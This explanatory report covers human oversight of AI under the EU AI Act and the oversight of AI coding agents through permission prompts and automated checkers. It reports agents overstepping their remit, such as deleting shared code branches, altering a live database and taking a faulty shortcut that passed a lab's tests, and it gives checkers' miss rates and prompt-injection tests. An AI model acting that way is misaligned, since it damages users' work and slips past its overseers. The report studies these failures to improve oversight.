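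- Report serious incidents immediately.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at their workplace.

Suspension is an override by the whole organization, and it works only if someone can still do the job without the machine.

Keeping logs for only six months would not be enough for a breast screening programme, which needs the AI's original scores when interval cancers appear years later. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period suited to the system's purpose, so a regulator could insist on a longer one.

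Article 26 lets deployers organize their own staff and sets no minimum number of overseers. Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars would not in itself have breached such a rule, unless the maker's instructions called for two. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an IAPP article for privacy professionals, criticizes organizations for often using an organizational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether they have the time, training or authority to overrule the system.

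Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can supply a good warning display, but the employer decides how many cases each person must review in an hour. A change in 2026 also weakened the general duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff and now must only support its development, according to *AI governance* (2026), a guide by the software company WunderGraph. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent.

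### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

If two people each wrongly confirm one false match in ten and wrongly reject one true match in ten, and they judge independently, both will confirm about one false match in 100. However, both will confirm 81 percent of true matches, compared with 90 percent for one person.

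A second check helps less if the second person sees the first person's verdict. The EDPS notes that checking in parallel, where neither person knows the other's decision, reduces bias from the first judgement compared with checking one after the other. The word "separately" in the Act fits parallel checking better, although it does not clearly forbid showing the second person the first verdict. Even with parallel checking, both people may be comparing the same two blurry pictures. Checking the identity document of the person being identified would be more independent.

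The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in these settings. Article 26 provides some protection when police use remote biometric identification on recordings to search for a suspect. They usually need authorization from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, and they may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

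### Dates, guidance and standards at the end of 2026

Most high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late again. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. Some systems in use today may therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

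The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers which systems are high-risk but does not explain how to carry out oversight. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) highlights the clarification that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Otherwise an organization could avoid the oversight duties by claiming that it already had an overseer.

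Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing technical detail. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the two bodies missed the deadlines of April and August 2025.

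By then the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286, and the others were still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 covers providers' quality management under Article 17. Following it therefore gives no presumption of compliance with Article 14. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that combines logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO and IEC have worked on guidance about oversight. Until the Commission cites a standard on human oversight, providers have no harmonised measure of it, such as a minimum share of errors that overseers should catch.

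The choice of measures will depend partly on who attends the standards meetings. WITNESS, a human rights group that sits on the European committee, describes meetings filled overwhelmingly by company representatives in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), and expects the remaining standards by early 2027. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Companies know their systems best, but they have an interest in tests that are cheap to pass.

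### A camera system at a power station

A system that watches a power station's fence and sends guards a video clip when it detects an intruder is probably high-risk under the draft guidance. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists cameras that directly protect a site's perimeter as high-risk safety components. But it excludes patrol robots in heating plants that can only detect problems, because they cannot intervene. A camera that only alerts guards cannot intervene either, so a seller could argue that its system should also be excluded.

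The same guidance excludes software that warns a grid control centre of a possible outage, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for failures to warn, such as the alarms that never sounded in Ohio in 2003.

If the camera system is high-risk, the five points could lead to these duties and tests. The details are examples, since no standard prescribes them yet.

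| Overseer must be able to | Maker supplies | Power station provides | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and notice faults | Detection rates by distance, light and weather; a warning when a camera fails | Guards who know the weak spots | Cover a lens and time how long guards take to notice |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Live video as well as flagged clips; examples of missed intruders | Practice with those examples | Send a staged intruder past a camera with its alerts switched off |
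| Interpret the output | An explanation of what the confidence score means | Training on typical false alarms | Show guards 100 old clips and count correct judgements |
| Override an alert | A cancel button that updates every recipient's screen | Written authority to cancel | Cancel a test alert and check who still thinks it is active |
| Stop the system | A stop control and a clear "not monitoring" message | Enough guards to patrol the fence | Stop the system at night and time the first patrol |

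The stop control requires the most thought. A machine tool is usually safe when it stops, but stopping a camera system leaves the fence unwatched. The operator must therefore staff a patrol to keep the site safe when the system stops. A lone night guard cannot both watch the live cameras and walk the fence.

The EDPS recommends that training cover how the system works, examples of its failures, the permitted actions and the purpose of the human check. It also suggests telling people which kind of error matters more. At the power station, guards should know that an unnecessary walk to the fence takes a few minutes, whereas dismissing a real alarm could let an intruder reach the transformers.

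The operator could also test detection and response together. Suppose the fence has 12 sections and someone tries to cross each one by day and by night, once walking and once crawling, for a total of 48 staged intrusions. The system flags 45 of them (94 percent), and guards respond properly to 43 of those 45 (96 percent). Together they stopped 43 of 48 intruders, or 90 percent, though with so few trials the true figure could be between about 78 and 95 percent. If the three intruders the system missed were all crawling at night on the north side, the operator would know where to add a light or a patrol.

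Tests with staged intruders do not measure false alarms. If the system sends 60 alerts a night and each takes two minutes to check, a guard spends two hours on them. The station could see this workload in the logs it must already keep. Article 14 sets no limit on alarms per operator, but the station could borrow the limits used in control rooms. It would also have to tell its workers about the system, because the cameras will film them.

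### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing them, and they let agencies and software vendors shift responsibility to that person when something goes wrong.

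Green proposed replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public could then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports his claim about ability, including the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions. But the results depended on the conditions, since people in the 1993 complacency experiment did well when watching the gauges was their only task. Oversight is more feasible when an employer gives the overseer enough time and no competing work, and Article 26 could help by requiring "necessary support". The safety office in Baltimore County correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert within two minutes, so the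 Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* goes too far in claiming there is no evidence that oversight works.

Green's point about blame is harder to answer. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The Act improves on relying on the individual by putting duties on makers and deployers, but it does not stop a company from blaming a guard after an accident. The EDPS says overseers should not become scapegoats, and that when someone misses an alert, investigators should examine the number of alerts, the procedures and the design of the display.

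The EDPS's 2025 guidance sets out what organizations should do to create the four conditions described in the background section. Overseers need decent working conditions, enough time for each case and confidence that their employer will not punish them for overriding the system. Like Green, the EDPS rejects the idea that oversight can justify deploying a defective system.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre showed that one of the four conditions, that overseers' intentions fit their role, is difficult to guarantee. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some received recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Competence and a stop button would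 not have helped, because they were not trying to correct the bias.

Laux's proposal, which the EDPS also describes, comes closer to Green's. Laux would require organizations to justify each deployment in a detailed report and publish the results of testing their oversight. He would also rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and let affected people go to court.

The Act includes a small part of this. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* (2024), public bodies and some private organizations must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must describe the oversight measures in that assessment. They don't have to include evidence that the measures work, and critical infrastructure is exempt from the assessment. The maker of the power station's cameras would normally assess its own compliance, with no public review.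 Green's requirement for evidence could apply there without a public vote if the maker had to include results from tests with real guards in its technical file.

### Measuring whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with trials as ways of checking compliance. A checklist is cheap and can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. A trial with real overseers costs more and is specific to one workplace, but it can measure whether they stop the system when they should. Regulators could use checklists for every system and require trials where a missed error could injure someone.

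Langer and colleagues suggest measuring how many wrong outputs overseers detect and override, how closely they follow the protocol, and the long-term results. They also recommend comparing different designs, for instance by giving some overseers a different display.

The number of overrides is easy to collect but says little without knowing which outputs were wrong. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases, as the EDPS reports. They may have relied on it too much, or it may have been right most of the time. The following invented figures show the problem for a system that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases:

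| Overseer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Skilled | 70 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Unskilled | 70 | 20 | 50 | 130 |

The two overseers who step in have the same override rate, but one halves the errors and the other adds to them. In general, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its right outputs, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

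*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

If an overseer corrects half of a system's errors and the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, the overseer reduces the total number of errors only by overturning fewer than one in 18 of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong 1 percent of the time, the limit is about one in 200. As the system improves, the overseer has to be much more selective, and Bainbridge's question about why the operator's judgement should prevail becomes harder to answer.

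The formula counts all errors equally, which suits some jobs better than others. If missing one intruder is as bad for the power station as 1,000 wasted patrols, guards should send patrols for many clips that turn out to be harmless, and their error count will rise even as the site becomes safer. The operator should therefore decide before the trial starts how much each kind of error matters.

A trial also needs correct answers that do not come from the system or its overseer. Planted cases, such as test images in airport X-rays, provide them quickly. Later outcomes, such as interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), are more realistic but take longer. The EDPS suggests having people in some jobs record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This can reduce automation bias, and it lets an employer compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on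 the same cases. If the two together do no better than the machine alone, the employer needs to change the display, the workload or the training, or find another safeguard.

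## People who approve the actions of AI agents

The power-station guard in the previous section might judge 60 alerts a night. A programmer who works with an AI agent can face several hundred decisions a day if the agent pauses for permission before each action. An AI agent combines a language model, which can write text and code, with tools that let it act. The user states a goal, and the model makes a plan and carries it out by using the tools to edit files, run commands, search the web or send messages. The model revises the plan as results come in, so the user also hands over many decisions about how to do the work.

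Most of the evidence concerns coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from the company's own use. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these mistakes to overeagerness, where an agent works on the user's task but goes further than the user intended.

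### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each step in advance, watch a live log, or review the work afterwards. Only advance approval reliably gives the person a chance to stop an action before it happens, but it takes a lot of attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day. Suppose a developer receives 300 requests and can spare an hour for them. That leaves

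3,600 seconds ÷ 300 = 12 seconds for each.

In twelve seconds, an approver can read a short command but not any script it runs. Reviewing 300 requests at two minutes each would take ten hours.

Someone watching a live log has to follow a changing plan at the agent's speed. Reviewing the log afterwards removes the time pressure, but it can be very long. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading.

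Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the speed of each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly's speed for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the error only when they retraced the agent's steps.

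### How often users say yes

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, up from 93 percent in its earlier article. But they reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have used that setting or told the program to stop asking about certain commands.

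Like an override rate, an approval rate does not measure how carefully people judge. Anthropic tested this care with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Anthropic's automated checker, described below, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers rejected only six commands that the checker allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6 percent).

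The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This pattern fits alarm fatigue, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6 percent, but the experiment cannot show how much more. Anthropic makes the checker that performed better.

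### Reviewing code that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who reviewed an agent's work after it had finished. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and all had at least basic Python programming skills. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the supplied checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

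Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 hidden defects for which the study had a result. In 34 (79 percent) of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Stage of the review | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
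| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop came between the first two stages, where people checked the code but not for anything in particular. For example, one program should have subtracted refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

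The participants wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked. Overall, people who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, this difference disappeared or reversed, so eye movements were not a reliable sign of careful checking. Time was a better sign, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

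Programming skill also helped, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results, although practice may explain part of the increase.

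A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this result needs repeating. The tasks were also short, the defects were artificial, and success ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest.

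### Handing approval to a checker

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command. Anthropic introduced an automated alternative, auto mode, on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April.

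In auto mode, actions that only read information go ahead immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers keep earlier versions of their files and can review or undo changes. A separate AI model judges most other actions. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then looks more carefully at anything it would block. It sees the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. This makes the check more independent, but Anthropic trained both models, so they may share some weaknesses.

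When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the limits for actions that need no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under the old system, but the checker approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases, and the other three reached a person.

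Anthropic still lets users overrule the system in advance by writing rules that always block an action or always ask about it. These rules apply before the checker sees the action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, requests to control other applications on the user's computer still go to the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this, and one at the self-driving company Nuro who personally approves comments on colleagues' code. Anthropic selected these customers for its own website, so they may not be typical.

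The handover saves developers time. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. Whether the handover also reduces safety depends on what the checker misses and how carefully developers reviewed the agent's actions before.

### What the checker misses

Anthropic first tested the checker on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

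An outside study produced very different results. According to a second-hand account, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the checker missed 81 percent of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

| Test cases | Tested by | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
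| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| Artificial attacks, after improvements to the checker | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 7% |
| Artificial overeager actions, OpenAI's checker | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | Outside study reported by Machine Heart | 81% |

The miss rate depends heavily on which cases the testers choose. None of these tests measured misses in a random sample of ordinary work, and the two companies ran or commissioned most of them. To measure false alarms, OpenAI checked how often its checker approved actions that users had already approved. The rate was 99.1 percent, but users who approve almost everything are a poor standard for what is safe.

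Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take control of an agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the company's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for the checker to stop.

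Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. At the published rates, the checker would miss 17 percent of those and wrongly block 0.4 percent of the rest, so it would stop about eight dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. Only one block in six would be justified, but after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try again. The two missed actions matter more because nobody reviews them before they happen. A person who caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate would miss nearly nine of the ten. Anthropic itself considers the checker arguably worse than a person who approves every action carefully.

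Data from real use also favour the checker, but they are hard to interpret because users chose their own mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. People who followed the advice to supervise risky work by hand would have put the sessions with the most potential for harm in the manual group.

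### Three views of what people should do

Passi and Singh argue that people in the loop can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can observe its actions and can control it. They say developers have concentrated on pause buttons and approval requests because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. They want users to be able to click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want employers to give overseers time, authority and access to records after an incident.

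Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, and they did not test whether these features help people catch errors. The Python study suggests that access to the work is not enough. Participants could read, run and change all the code but still missed most of the hidden defects, because they often did not know what to test. Showing people which requirements the automatic checks did not test might help more than a fuller record of the agent's steps.

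Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the attention and skill that the job requires. Passi wrote both reports, so their agreement does not count as two independent opinions. The August paper lists ways to keep reviewers engaged. It draws on earlier research and does not test them with agents, and the evidence for them is uneven:

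| Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Earlier experiments with AI advice found less overreliance, but people may dislike such systems |
| Employers plant known errors in the agent's work | Frequent targets with feedback helped people in visual searches; in the Python study, extra alertness faded quickly |
| Employers track how long reviews take | Successful reviews in the Python study took longer, but tracking is also a form of surveillance |
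| Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | A break restored performance in Mackworth's clock test |
| Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Ten minutes of manual work improved later monitoring in the laboratory |
| Employers track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | None yet; this is a new proposal |

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train future agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for confident summaries instead of correct work. Developers could reduce this risk by checking approvals against independent judgements before using them for training.

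A third approach is to ask for approval less often, so that operators can focus the same attention on fewer actions. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for crew members who monitor cyber-security alerts on submarines. The system would log every decision it handled alone. Depending on the risk and the operator's workload, it would ask the operator to check one step, audit the whole case or refer it to experts on shore. It would also require periodic reviews to keep the operator in practice. The proposal is a concept with no test results.

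A developer with 300 requests and one spare hour could examine 30 actions for two minutes each instead of 300 for 12 seconds. Suppose five of the 300 cannot be undone, such as sending a message to a customer. Reviewing those five takes ten minutes and leaves time for a random sample of 25 others. If the agent makes a mistake in one action in 100, the chance that the sample includes at least one mistake in a five-day week is

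1 − 0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 72 percent.

If the developer recognizes only 40 percent of the mistakes examined, about the success rate in the Python study, the chance of catching one falls to 39 percent. For mistakes that occur once in 1,000 actions, the chance is about 5 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal an agent's frequent mistakes, but it will usually miss a rare, disastrous one.

Making actions reversible limits the damage from errors that the sample misses, if somebody eventually notices them. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file in seconds, but the refund error could produce wrong balances for months. Staff may be able to restore deleted data from a backup, but they cannot make a leaked password secret again.

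*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for catching some irreversible harm in advance. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives an automated approver a short report of what changed. The typical report is 0.9 kilobytes, perhaps 150 words, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record. In one example, a user asked an agent to run a database update that also deleted three tables. Claude Code's checker allowed it. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed.

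A person could use the same report. Judging a list of effects is easier than working out what a command will do, so 12 seconds might be enough for many requests. But an isolated copy cannot show how a customer will react to a message or whether a payment is going to the right person, so those decisions would still need the full two minutes.
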